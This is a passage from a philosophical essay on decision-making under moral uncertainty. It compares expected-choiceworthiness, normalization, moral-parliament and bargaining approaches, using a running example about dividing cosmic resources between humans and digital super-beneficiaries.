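A result about ever larger populations might never apply to a real choice, so Greaves and Ord try some numbers. They divide a person's credence between the total view and a person-affecting theory that counts only people who already exist or will exist whatever happens. They assume the two theories value an existing person's well-being equally.

For extinction, they suppose that humanity will last another million years on average, with seven billion new people per century who each live for a hundred years, making 70 trillion future people. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) cites an estimate that about 100 billion people have lived so far, so the assumed number of future people is 700 times that. The present generation can reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being.

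The well-being sacrificed equals that of seven million whole lives, and the expected gain is 70 trillion divided by 100,000, or 700 million lives. Making the sacrifice is therefore worse by seven million lives' worth of well-being on the person-affecting theory, but better by 693 million on the total view, which is 99 times as much. So the sacrifice has the higher expected value whenever a person's credence in the total view is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting theory.

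The figures for space settlement are more lopsided. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity could settle one in a million of the galaxy's planets, or about 100,000. Each settlement would last 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. To make this possible, people on Earth would have to accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. If one unit is the well-being of everyone on Earth for a year, the loss is 10 units and the gain is 100,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 × 0.5, or a billion. The total view then favours settlement about 100 million times as strongly as the other theory opposes it, so a relative credence of about one in 100 million in the total view is enough for maximizing expected choiceworthiness to recommend settlement. Even ten settlements that lasted only a thousand years would produce a gain of 500 units, or 490 after subtracting the loss. The ratio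 would then be 49, and a relative credence of roughly 2% would be enough.

Greaves and Ord acknowledge that these inputs are guesses, but the second ratio is so large that much more pessimistic guesses would lead to the same answer. The rule's answers in these two cases are also fairly easy to accept, because most people already want humanity to survive and few object strongly to settling other planets. Makins calls the effect "swamping" and observes that it comes from the same sensitivity to stakes that makes wearing a seatbelt sensible. That doesn't settle whether swamping discredits the rule. If the calculation counts super-beneficiaries instead of future humans, the rule can recommend something that many people find appalling.

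### Applying the rule to policies A, B and C

Suppose that someone has credence *p* in total utilitarianism and *q* in a human-centred theory, and that *p* and *q* add up to 1. On the human-centred theory, A is worth 1, C is worth 0.9 and B is worth nothing. These are Shulman and Bostrom's scores, with their "90% or more" taken as exactly 90%. On total utilitarianism, *K* times as much is at stake, so B is worth *K*, C is worth 0.9999*K* and A is worth so little that it can be ignored. The expected values are

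*EC*(A) = *q*

*EC*(B) = *pK*

*EC*(C) = 0.9999*pK* + 0.9*q*

Moving from B to C loses 0.0001*pK* and gains 0.9*q*, so C beats B only when *K* is below 9,000*q*/*p*. Similarly, C beats A only when *K* is above roughly 0.1*q*/*p*. The best policy depends on *K* as follows.

| Credence in total utilitarianism (*p*) | A is best if *K* is below about | C is best if *K* is between these figures | B is best if *K* is above |
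|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 and 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 and 81,000 | 81,000 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 9.9 and 891,000 | 891,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 and 8,991,000 | 8,991,000 |

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness favors the compromise, C, over a wide range of stakes. Someone who gives total utilitarianism a 1% chance should choose C even if half a million times as much is at stake on that theory. But at a million times as much, she should choose B and leave humans with nothing, although she is 99% confident in a theory on which B is the worst of the three policies. C achieves 99.99% of what is possible on the total view, but at those stakes the missing 0.01% outweighs, in expectation, everything at stake for humans.

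Greaves and Ord's settlement figures give a rough idea of how large *K* might be. Suppose the human-centred theory is concerned with a population the size of Earth's living well for a million years, or a million units. If humans settled all 100 billion of the galaxy's planets on the terms above, the result would be 10¹⁵ units. Super-beneficiaries who got 1,000 times as much well-being from the same resources, as Hong stipulates in one example, would produce 10¹⁸ units, making *K* a trillion. Under the rule, B is then better than C even for someone whose credence in total utilitarianism is one in 100 million. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that nearly the whole galaxy is habitable, but *K* could be a million times smaller and still exceed the limit for someone with a credence of 1%.

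A defender of humans might object that the human-centred theory in this example should count every additional happy human. The human stake would then also grow with the available resources, and *K* would be only 1,000. That makes B harder to justify, but it also removes the case for C. Value on both theories now rises in proportion to resources, so C's expected value is a weighted average of A's and B's and can't exceed the larger of the two. C is therefore never the single best policy. The choice is between giving everything to humans and giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and it depends on whether *p* is above 0.1%.

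### One human's resources

The 0.1% figure does not depend on the size of the cosmos. It also applies to a choice about a single parcel of resources that could sustain either one happy human, with 1 unit of well-being, or super-beneficiaries with 1,000 units between them. As before, total utilitarianism and the human-centred theory value the human's well-being equally, but the human-centred theory gives no value to the super-beneficiaries' well-being.

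Using the parcel for the human is worth 1 unit on both theories, so its expected value is 1. Using it for super-beneficiaries is worth 1,000 on total utilitarianism and nothing on the other theory, so its expected value is 1,000*p*, where *p* is the credence in total utilitarianism. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness therefore recommends replacement when *p* is above 0.1%. At a credence of 1%, replacement has ten times the expected value of keeping the human. If super-beneficiaries were only 120 times as efficient, as in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, the threshold would be about 0.83%.

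The same reasoning applies to each further parcel, so the rule recommends the same thing for a planet with 100 humans as for a galaxy with trillions. An astronomical future makes the total view's advantage much larger, but the rule can favour replacement without one.

This calculation also helps to explain the limit on *K*. Humans get 0.9 units of value from the share that C reserves for them, and super-beneficiaries would get 0.0001*K* from it, which is *K*/9,000 times as much. At a credence of 1%, the limit of 891,000 therefore means that maximizing expected choiceworthiness recommends C only if super-beneficiaries would get less than 99 times as much from the reserved share as humans do. The real ratio would probably be much higher than the efficiency figure, because humans would be very rich under C and much of their wealth would add little to their well-being. The single-parcel test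 is more favorable to humans because it gives them only what they need.

### How low would the credence have to be?

One objection is that a theory is too demanding if it requires humanity to give up everything. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar complaint, that the rule would require enormous donations from anyone who thinks there is some chance that Peter Singer is right about our duties to the poor. They reply that a theory's demands are a reason to have less credence in it. Someone who has already lowered her credence for that reason would be counting the demands twice if she also held them against the rule. By this reasoning, people who find replacement monstrous should account for that by choosing a small *p*.

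An enquirer's credence in total utilitarianism would have to be very small for expected choiceworthiness not to favor replacement. Greaves and Ord think that an honest enquirer's credence in the total view and its critical-level relatives should probably not be less than about 1%, because many serious philosophers accept such views and the alternatives do badly. Her credence in total utilitarianism should be lower, since it adds a duty to bring about the best outcome. She may also doubt that software can have well-being at all. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it can, the expected value of replacement on one parcel falls from 1,000*p* to 100*p*, and the threshold rises to 1%. Such doubts could easily reverse the verdict for a cautious person, but they protect humans less if evidence accumulates that digital minds are conscious.

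A more promising defence is to argue that the human-centred theory should give a human a value higher than 1. Preserving a human might matter for reasons besides well-being, perhaps because taking a living person's resources is a grave wrong. At a credence of 1% in total utilitarianism, maximizing expected choiceworthiness favours keeping the human if these reasons make her survival worth at least about ten times her well-being. At 50%, her survival would have to be worth 999 times her well-being.

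The survival of humanity as a whole could have much more weight than that. Suppose that on one theory it is worth as much as the well-being of eight billion people, and that 10,000 people are enough to secure it. Giving their resources to super-beneficiaries would gain about ten million units on total utilitarianism and lose eight billion on the other theory. Even someone who is 99% confident in total utilitarianism should then let the 10,000 keep their resources. This would prevent replacement in the strict sense, since some humans would live on with resources. It would do little for everyone else, because once the 10,000 are secure, the earlier test applies to each further parcel of resources. The result is close to the "token number" of humans that Shiller was willing to allow.

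Under this rule, moral uncertainty can be a reason for replacement. A person who is nearly certain that humans should keep their resources may have to give them to digital minds, unless some theory she takes seriously gives human survival much more weight than human well-being alone would justify. Shulman and Bostrom, who cite Greaves and Ord on this point, acknowledge this possibility but find it more plausible that a share of resources should be reserved for existing humans. They don't specify a method that would lead to that answer.

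## How much depends on putting theories on a common scale?

The calculations that favoured policy B gave a unit of human well-being the same value under every theory. This is one intertheoretic comparison, a rule for putting different moral theories' values on one scale. A different rule can reverse the result even if the theories and a person's credence in them stay the same.

Greaves and Ord show this with two small populations.

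| Population | Number of people | Average well-being | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| Larger | 16 | 25 | 400 |

Which population has the higher expected value depends on how units on the average view convert into units on the total view, and neither view implies a conversion rate. Suppose someone has equal credence in the two views and takes these numbers at face value. The larger population is worse by 25 on the average view and better by 200 on the total view, so its expected value is higher by ½ × (−25) + ½ × 200, or 87.5. But the average view implies only a ranking of outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so scores of 50 million and 25 million would express it just as well as 50 and 25. With those scores, the larger population comes out worse by about 12.5 million. The smaller population comes out better whenever one unit on the average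 view counts for more than eight on the total view.

### Is there a right exchange rate?

Sceptics think theories have no common scale. If a theory implies that a guaranteed outcome is exactly as good as an even chance of a better or a worse one, then on that theory its value lies halfway between theirs. Judgements like this establish the relative sizes of gaps in value within a theory, but not how those gaps compare with the gaps in another theory. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) quotes the philosopher John Broome, who holds that most theories of value are incomparable in this way, so expected value can rarely help with uncertainty about value. If Broome is right, the earlier calculations don't support any of the three policies.

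Even closely related theories can be hard to compare. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with a prioritarian theory on which a life's value is the square root of its length. Suppose a drug would save someone's life and give them nine more years. For a 16-year-old, those years are worth 9 units to a utilitarian and √25 − √16, or 1 unit, to a prioritarian. For a 64-year-old, they are still worth 9 to the utilitarian but about 0.54 to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units if the theories are scaled so that saving the 16-year-old has the same value on both, but about 16.5 if they are scaled to match on the 64-year-old.

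MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless reject general scepticism, because some comparisons seem obvious. Killing animals is a much graver wrong if they have the same rights as humans than if they don't. Content-based methods build on cases like this, where two theories partly overlap. Utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count can still agree on the value of a human life, which gives them a common unit. Total utilitarianism and the human-centred theory overlap in the same way if they differ only about whose well-being matters, and the earlier calculations relied on that overlap.

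Another answer is that every theory already has a place on a universal scale of moral value. "Utilitarianism" would then name a family of theories that agree about every ranking but disagree about how much everything matters. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who values her friends' welfare above strangers' and then decides that everyone's counts equally. She could conclude that her friends matter less than she had thought, or that strangers matter as much as her friends always did. Both conclusions lead to the same rankings, but more is at stake if the second is right.

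On a universal scale, a person needs a credence in each version of a theory. Greaves and Ord call a version "hysterical" if everything matters a million times more on it than seems natural, and they recommend having very low credence in it. Low credence may not stop such versions from changing the recommendation. Suppose someone has 1% credence in total utilitarianism, on which a trillion times as much is at stake as on the human-centred theory. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness recommends B. If she moves 1% of her credence in the human-centred theory to a version on which everything matters a quadrillion times more, the theory's expected stakes rise about ten trillion times and the recommendation changes to C. An equally extreme version of total utilitarianism could change it back.

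Greaves and Ord also describe a subjectivist position, on which a rational person must settle on some way of comparing theories but can choose from many. Two people with identical credences could then reasonably differ, one choosing B and the other C.

### Policies A, B and C on equal ranges

Structural methods depend only on the pattern of a theory's scores, not on what the theory values. The simplest is range normalization, which Ted Lockhart proposed for moral theories. It gives each theory's worst option a score of 0 and its best option a score of 1.

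| Policy | Total utilitarianism | Human-centred theory |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything to humans | 0 | 1 |
| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | 1 | 0 |
| C: 0.01% to humans | 0.9999 | 0.9 |

Let *p* again be the credence in total utilitarianism. C beats A when 0.9999*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) is greater than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be above about 9.1%. C beats B when 0.9(1 − *p*) is greater than 0.0001*p*, so *p* must be below about 99.99%. The compromise therefore wins over almost the whole range of credences, and humans keep everything when *p* is below about 9.1%. Someone with a credence of 1% now chooses A however much super-beneficiaries could gain, whereas on the earlier scale they had to choose B once the stakes were high enough.

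Variance normalization rescales each theory's scores so that their average squared distance from the mean is the same for every theory. If the three policies have equal weight, this moves the lower threshold only slightly, to 9.5%, and leaves the upper one at about 99.99%.

Greaves and Ord's own results on extinction and space settlement relied on a content-based scale, and they acknowledge how much this matters. Under structural methods, they write, "all bets are off". Overpowering is still possible under some of these methods, but they call it "an entirely open question" whether it would happen with realistic numbers. The case for expecting a 1% credence in total utilitarianism to lead to replacement therefore depends on the content-based comparison.

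### Adding an option nobody would choose

Suppose we add a cosmos full of suffering to the options. On total utilitarianism, it is as far below A as B is above A. On the human-centred theory, it scores 0, the same as B, because humans get nothing in either. Nobody would choose it on either theory, but adding it doubles the range of values on total utilitarianism. Range normalization now gives the suffering cosmos 0, A 0.5, C 0.99995 and B 1 on that theory, while the human-centred scores stay the same.

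Moving from A to C now gains about 0.5*p* instead of about *p*, and still loses 0.1(1 − *p*), so the lower threshold rises to about 16.7%. Someone with a credence of 12% in total utilitarianism should choose C from the original list and A from the longer one, although her beliefs about A and C haven't changed. This menu dependence also affects variance normalization, where the lower threshold rises from 9.5% to about 14.8%.

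A worse cosmos has a larger effect. If it were 99 times as far below A as B is above A, the threshold would be about 91%. If, instead, the suffering cosmos also contained suffering humans, and were as far below B on the human-centred theory as A is above B, both ranges would double and the threshold would return to 9.1%.

Removing an option can matter even more. If super-beneficiaries already control so much that A is no longer possible, only B and C remain. Range normalization then gives B a score of 1 and C a score of 0 on total utilitarianism, and the reverse on the human-centred theory, so B is better whenever *p* is above 50%. When A was available, C was better than B up to 99.99%. On total utilitarianism, the reserved share loses one ten-thousandth of the available value, but that loss now counts as much as everything humans would lose under B.

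With only two options, range normalization turns the choice into a vote weighted by credence, so someone who divides her credence equally among three theories could have to choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer a broad method, which scales theories over all the sets of options a person might face, weighted by how probable each set was before she had any evidence. Changing the current options then doesn't alter the scale, and some decisions can be more important on one theory than on another.

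The broad method is very hard to use because nobody knows where policy C falls among all possible options. Partly for this reason, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour the narrow method, which uses only the options at hand. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree, even though MacAskill and Ord worked on both texts.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about joint research with the same three philosophers, reports that any method that respects unanimous preferences among theories and doesn't simply follow one theory must depend to some extent on irrelevant options. The post finds that range normalization has surprisingly good formal properties, such as being unaffected when the same option is listed twice. Under variance normalization, listing B twice, perhaps with servers of two different colours, lowers the threshold for choosing C over A from 9.5% to 8.3%. MacAskill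 and colleagues avoid this by giving each option a weight that its duplicates must share, but someone still has to choose the weights.

### When value has no ceiling

*No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's essay in *Better Futures* (2025), compares ways to put theories on a common scale for someone who is unsure whether value has a limit. Value grows in proportion to resources on an unbounded view, such as the total view, but approaches a limit on a bounded view, so a pleasant society within our solar system might achieve most of the possible value. The human-centred theory in the running example resembles a bounded view, since humans get 90% of the value from 0.01% of the resources.

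Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three versions of utilitarianism and give them equal credence.

| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pleasant society in our solar system | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A cautious strategy has a 90% chance of the pleasant society, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious strategy has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we score the near-best future as the best one and dystopia as the worst, averaging the scores in the table gives the cautious strategy about 0.5 and the ambitious one about −333. But these averages rest on the assumption that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on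 all three views.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the views in pairs. On both the unbounded view and the view bounded only above, there is no limit to how bad suffering can be, so a natural way to compare them is to treat the worst future as equally bad on both. This multiplies every score in the unbounded column by 10,000. The cautious strategy then scores about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667, so the ranking reverses. Under variance normalization, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the cautious strategy slightly ahead.

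Moorhouse and MacAskill reject range normalization, which scales each theory by its best and worst possible futures, because it makes a theory's weight depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under range normalization, that discovery would have cut the unbounded view's weight in ordinary decisions to less than a billionth of what it had been, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd. On the variance and pairwise methods, which they consider the most plausible, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded one. They tentatively conclude that unbounded views should usually have more influence over choices among good futures.

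This weakens the case for treating total utilitarianism and a human-centred theory with a ceiling as equals. It is less relevant to objections based on rights or loyalty, since all three views in the example are utilitarian. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention a way to resist their conclusion. Some other kind of world might allow much more value than ours, and an unbounded view might need most of its influence there, leaving it little influence over actual decisions.

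### Should theories have an equal say?

Lockhart defended range normalization as a fair way for theories to compete, like an election in which every vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example of what can happen without such a rule. Someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but has 0.0001% credence in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both views value a life equally, she shouldn't lie even to save billions of people. Normalization is meant to keep her from having to follow a theory she thinks is almost certainly false.

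Range normalization doesn't always give theories an equal say. MacAskill and colleagues suppose that Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion people living in agony. Giving both theories the same range makes one lie as bad as that outcome, so she may not lie to a murderer to save her family. The ban puts nearly every option at the top or bottom of its range, while most options on the utilitarian theory fall near the middle. Variance normalization corrects for this by shrinking the ban's range, and MacAskill and colleagues argue that it is the best way to give theories an equal say.

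The main objection to equalizing the stakes across theories is that fairness is owed to people, not theories. If little is at stake on one theory and a great deal on another, a method that makes the stakes equal misrepresents at least one of them. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarians who count only humans with utilitarians who also count animals, valuing each animal at half a human. A world of 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. Giving the theories equal ranges would reduce the value of the 100 humans on the second theory from 100 to 20, as if people who came to care about animals had to care less about humans.

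Super-beneficiaries would make the distortion enormous. If a trillion times as much were at stake on total utilitarianism as on the human-centred theory, giving the two theories equal ranges would make a human's happiness count for only a trillionth as much on total utilitarianism as on the other. The 9.1% threshold would stay the same even if super-beneficiaries turned out to be a million times more efficient than expected. That stability protects humans, but it comes from ignoring plainly relevant information.

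MacAskill and colleagues would give theories equal influence only when there is no fact about how their stakes compare. The stakes of total utilitarianism and a human-centred theory can be compared if both value the same human well-being, so the earlier argument for B still applies to someone who divides her credence between them. A theory of rights may share no unit with either, and the result can then be very different.

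Suppose she has a credence of 10% in total utilitarianism, 40% in the human-centred theory and 50% in a rights-based theory that forbids B but permits A and C. MacAskill and colleagues would put the two welfare theories on one scale, then adjust their combined scores to have the same variance as the rights-based theory's scores. If a trillion times as much is at stake on total utilitarianism as on the human-centred theory, the expected scores are about 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.6 for C. If she had no credence in the rights-based theory, she would have to choose B. Even a 1% credence in that theory would make C the best policy.

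This protection holds only if the rights-based theory can't be compared with the others. If she thinks taking a person's resources would be as bad as letting a million people die, she has put rights and welfare on a common scale. A large enough gain for super-beneficiaries could then outweigh the rights violation.

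## What would a moral parliament decide?

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires an exchange rate between theories, and the choice among policies A, B and C can depend on the rate used. A moral parliament doesn't require one. A person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

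Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. His blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009) presents it as a metaphor that is roughly right. In his example, someone has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism. The egoist delegates win most votes, but the utilitarians get what they consider most important by giving way on minor matters. The person might then live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gave the first formal account.

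### Delegates who expect a lottery

In the simplest version, the parliament has 100 delegates, one for each percentage point of credence. Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional chances voting. The delegates first negotiate, and they may propose new options or agree to support a compromise. Each then casts one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A bloc of 51 could ignore everyone else under plurality voting, but here even a single vote gives an option a 1% chance, so a large majority still has a reason to negotiate with a small minority.

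A real lottery would sometimes select an option that hardly anyone supported. Newberry and Ord therefore adopt a device from Bostrom's post, in which the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes always wins. Real legislators would soon realize that there is no lottery, but the delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord stipulate that they never do.

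Newberry and Ord try the procedure on Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a ban on eating pork. She would most enjoy the pork pie, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. Her favourite theory recommends the pie, and the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. But 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the clams and nobody strongly opposes the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry. The example gives no scores, so they base this on judgement rather than calculation.

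### Compromises that a straight line can miss

Newberry and Ord use a diagram with one axis for each of two theories to show how a moral parliament differs from expected choiceworthiness. One option is excellent on the first theory and barely tolerable on the second, and another is the opposite. Many people would prefer an option that is reasonably good on both.

On this diagram, options with equal expected choiceworthiness lie on a straight line. The person's credences and the exchange rate between the theories determine its slope. If one starts with such a line beyond all the options and slides it towards the origin without turning it, the first option it touches is the best. If a compromise lies below the line that joins the two extreme options, the sliding line touches one of the extremes first, whatever its slope. If the compromise lies just above the joining line, the sliding line touches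 it first only for a narrow range of slopes.

Policy C lies far above the line between A and B. Its scores of 0.9999 and 0.9 put it near the corner where both theories score 1. Lines with many different slopes touch C first, which is why it did so well when both theories had equal ranges. But as the stakes on total utilitarianism grow, the touching line tilts until it reaches B first. Higher stakes don't have this effect in the parliament, because a theory's power there depends only on how many delegates it has.

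Newberry and Ord suggest that some versions of the parliament could also choose compromises below the line, but their own voting rule doesn't seem to allow this. If each side has 50 delegates, a lottery between A and B is worth 0.5 to each, so both would refuse a policy that scores 0.45 on both theories. Changing how the seats are divided doesn't help, because one side gains whatever the other loses in the lottery. A policy can beat the lottery for both sides only if its two scores add up to more than 1, and every such policy lies above the line. Delegates who disliked risk might still accept a policy below it.

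### Sixty delegates against forty

Suppose someone has 60% credence in total utilitarianism and 40% in a human-centred theory. If the delegates make no deal, 60 of them vote for B and 40 for A. The total utilitarian delegates then expect a value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and the human-centred delegates expect 0.4. Policy C would give them 0.9999 and 0.9 respectively. Both sides therefore prefer C, which wins if all 100 delegates vote for it.

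The deal has to be binding, as the expected scores show.

| Total utilitarian delegates vote for | Human-centred delegates vote for | Expected score, total utilitarianism | Expected score, human-centred theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | C | 0.9999 | 0.9 |
| B | C | 0.99996 | 0.36 |
| C | A | 0.59994 | 0.94 |

Each side does a little better by voting for its own favourite, whatever the other side does. But if both do this, they end up in the first row, which is much worse for both than the second. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Newberry and Ord allow delegates to make deals, and since the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they keep their promises.

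None of these figures depends on comparing a unit of value on one theory with a unit on the other, so the delegates would make the same deal no matter how efficient super-beneficiaries are. The parliament can also include a theory of rights without an exchange rate between it and the other theories. Suppose there are 50 total utilitarian delegates, 30 human-centred ones and 20 from a theory that forbids B but permits A and C. If there is no deal and the rights delegates vote for A, there is a 50% chance of B, which they consider a grave wrong. C removes that risk, and the other two groups also prefer it to the lottery.

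The delegates could also add terms that require little sacrifice from either side. Shulman and Bostrom suggest measures to prevent the efficient production of extremely bad lives. Humanity can thrive without creating such lives, and under total utilitarianism their misery is an enormous loss.

### What a minority can get

If there are 99 total utilitarian delegates and one human-centred delegate, the lottery gives A a 1% chance. That risk lowers the majority's expected score by 0.01, while C lowers it by only 0.0001. The majority therefore prefers C, and the human-centred score rises from 0.01 to 0.9. The majority would accept C as long as more than one delegate in 10,000 was human-centred.

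If total utilitarianism is instead the minority, with a single delegate, the other 99 expect 0.99 from the lottery and refuse C, which is worth only 0.9 to them. They refuse C whenever total utilitarianism has less than 10% of the seats. But the delegates can look for another division, such as leaving humans half of all resources. That would probably be worth more than 0.99 to the majority, and it would give the lone total utilitarian delegate 0.5 instead of 0.01. With the same 1% credence in total utilitarianism, maximizing expected choiceworthiness could require giving everything to super-beneficiaries.

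All these deals require a suitable compromise. Suppose that only A and B are possible and that the delegates have nothing else to trade. With 51 total utilitarian delegates and 49 human-centred ones, everyone expects humans to have a 49% chance of keeping everything. But B has the most votes, so it wins outright and humans get nothing. The imaginary lottery protects minorities only by encouraging deals. When no deal is possible, the majority gets its way, as it would under plurality voting.

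B could also win if the human-centred theory counts every additional happy human equally. C would then be worth only about 0.0001 to the 40 human-centred delegates, who would rather take a 40% chance of A. Dividing the resources could not make both sides better off than the lottery would, because any gain for one side would be an equal loss for the other. B would then win with its 60 votes. The parliament's protection of humans therefore depends on humans needing only a small share of the resources to live very well.

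### Bargaining without a vote

Even when both sides want a compromise, the parliament doesn't determine which one they should choose. If there are 60 total utilitarian delegates and 40 human-centred ones, the total utilitarians would accept any human share up to 40%. The human-centred delegates would accept any share worth at least 0.4 to them, and that share could be smaller than the 0.01% in C.

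Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the vote and use a more precise model from economics. It starts from a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the option that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt weight the gains by credence, so for two theories the solution maximizes

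(*u*₁ − *d*₁)ᵖ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)¹⁻ᵖ

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are an option's scores on the two theories, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the disagreement point's scores, and *p* is the credence in the first theory. If a theory's scores all become a million times larger, the product grows by the same factor for every option, so the choice stays the same and the model needs no exchange rate.

One possible disagreement point gives each theory its lowest available score, which is 0 for both theories in the running example. Policies A and B each have a product of 0, because each leaves one theory with no gain, while C has a product of about 0.96 at credences of 60% and 40%. C is the solution whenever the credence in total utilitarianism is between 10% and 99.99%, the same range in which both sides of the parliament prefer C to the lottery. At a credence of 1%, the solution is a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a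 10% chance of C.

The two procedures differ when only A and B are available. With the same disagreement point, the Nash solution is a real lottery in which each policy's chance equals the credence in the theory that favours it. If someone has 49% credence in the human-centred theory, the Nash solution would give humans a 49% chance of keeping everything, whereas Newberry and Ord's parliament would give them none.

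Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider using a lottery between the theories' favourite options as the disagreement point, or using the result of doing nothing. The second choice would make the starting position more important than the credences. If humans own everything and would keep it if the bargaining failed, the starting position is already the best outcome under the human-centred theory. Every alternative is worse under that theory, so the solution is A even if the person has only 1% credence in it. If super-beneficiaries already own everything, the solution is B even at 1% credence in total utilitarianism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if theories failed to agree. They recommend choosing a disagreement point that gives satisfactory results, but this makes it hard to use the model to settle a dispute about which results are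 satisfactory.

They tentatively conclude that the model is worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. One reason is that it can give different answers when someone considers decisions separately or together, a problem that also affects Newberry and Ord's parliament. Another is its treatment of lotteries. They describe a donor who is torn between helping poor people and helping animals and feels drawn to split the money. The model can justify a split, but it can rate tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner just as highly. This seems especially hard to accept when the decision is whether to replace humans. If every additional human counts equally, then under the model someone with credences of 60% and 40% should be indifferent between reserving 40% of all resources for humans and running a 60% risk that humans lose everything.

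### Giving each theory its own share

The property rights theory, described in a 2022 report for the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, uses a market instead of a parliament. Each moral theory has an imaginary agent who owns a share of a person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The agents can spend their shares or trade with one another.

Its main example is a banker who has 60% credence that global health is by far the best use of her donations and 40% credence that helping future generations is. Under the theory, she should split the money 60/40. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would usually mean giving all of it to one cause. For example, if each moral view implies that its top cause does five times as much good per dollar as the other, and the two views share a scale, maximizing expected choiceworthiness would mean giving everything to global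 health.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a version called Moral Marketplace Theory. The proportional split is the disagreement point, and the Nash solution determines which deals the agents make. They imagine Jane, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. One agent would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, so their donations would cancel out. Both agents think malaria nets do some good, so they agree to spend all the money on nets.

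Policies A, B and C offer less room for trade. With 40% credence in the human-centred theory, its agent starts with 40% of all resources, which is enough to bring the human score very close to 1. Accepting C would lower that score to 0.9, and the total utilitarian agent has nothing to offer in return in this decision. Humans therefore keep their 40%, which is 4,000 times their share under C. Even 1% credence in the human-centred theory would secure 1% of all resources for humans.

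Nash bargaining that starts from each theory's worst outcome gives humans much less. Suppose the human-centred score for a human share of *s* is about *s*/(*s* + 0.000011), so that 0.01% of resources scores roughly 0.9. If the parties can choose any division, credences of 60% and 40% give humans about 0.27% of resources. Their share is small because they gain so little from each further unit.

The Happier Lives Institute report objects to this feature of the Nash model on the grounds that there is no reason for a theory's share to depend on its attitude to risk. In the banker's case, one version of the model cuts the global health theory's share from 60% to about half if that theory becomes averse to risk. The objection has a reasonable answer in the case of super-beneficiaries. Raising the human share from 0.27% to 40% increases the human-centred score from about 0.996 to just under 1, but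 reduces the total utilitarian score from about 0.997 to 0.6. Someone who wants a good result on both theories should therefore prefer the smaller share, although someone who thinks each theory is entitled to control resources in proportion to its credence will prefer the larger one.

If A, B and C are the only options, the agents have no resources to divide. The property rights theory then gives each agent a chance of deciding the outcome equal to the credence in its theory. Both agents would rather have C than take that chance. Humans might therefore get 40% if the person can divide resources freely, but 0.01% if the person must choose from a short list.

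### The choice of voting rule

Newberry and Ord concede that specifying the best moral parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. An online tool from the research organisation Rethink Priorities shows how much the details can matter. Users fill a parliament with delegates from different worldviews and choose a method for dividing money among charitable projects.

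Each worldview has settings for which creatures and generations matter, what makes their lives go well, whether preventing harm matters more than creating benefits, and how much risk is acceptable. The tool's 19 hypothetical projects have matching settings for whom they help and how. Each project also has settings for how much good it would do if it succeeded and how likely it is to fail or backfire. The tool combines these settings to calculate how strongly each worldview supports each project.

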